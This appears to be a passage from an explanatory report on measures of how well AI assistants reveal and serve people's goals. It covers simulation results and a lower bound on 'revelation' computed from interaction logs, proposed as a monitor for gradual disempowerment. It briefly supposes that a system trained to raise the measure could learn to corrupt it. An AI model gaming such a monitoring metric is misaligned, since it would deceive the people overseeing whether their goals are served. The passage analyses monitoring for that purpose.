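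Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the measures in 50,000 random situations with eight actions and five outcomes, where each outcome was a possible goal. The chain held in every situation, with averages of 0.59 bits for E, 0.50 for revelation and 0.27 for B. They also checked which situation in each group of 50 scored highest on each measure. E and revelation had the same top situation in 58% of groups, and revelation and B did in 42%. None of the situations had useless switches or swapped wiring, which would probably lower the agreement.

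For systems already in use, a further lower bound on revelation can be calculated from two statistics in records of interactions: how often people attain the goal they pursue, and how many of the possible goals an average episode satisfies, intended or not. If there are ten possible goals, people attain theirs 80% of the time, and an average episode satisfies 1.5 of them, then chance alone would satisfy a given goal 15% of the time. Comparing 80% with 15% gives a bound of about 1.5 bits. A fall in this bound over the years could be a sign of gradual disempowerment.

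They recommend it only for monitoring, because a system trained to increase it could learn to corrupt the measurement. Even as a monitor it can mislead. If people never attained the goal they pursued but the average episode still satisfied 1.5 others, the bound would be about 0.23 bits, because consistent failure also carries information about what they wanted. Anyone using it therefore also needs to track the success rate and know what people were trying to do. Assistants like those of Cannell and of Myers and colleagues had been designed to work without that knowledge.
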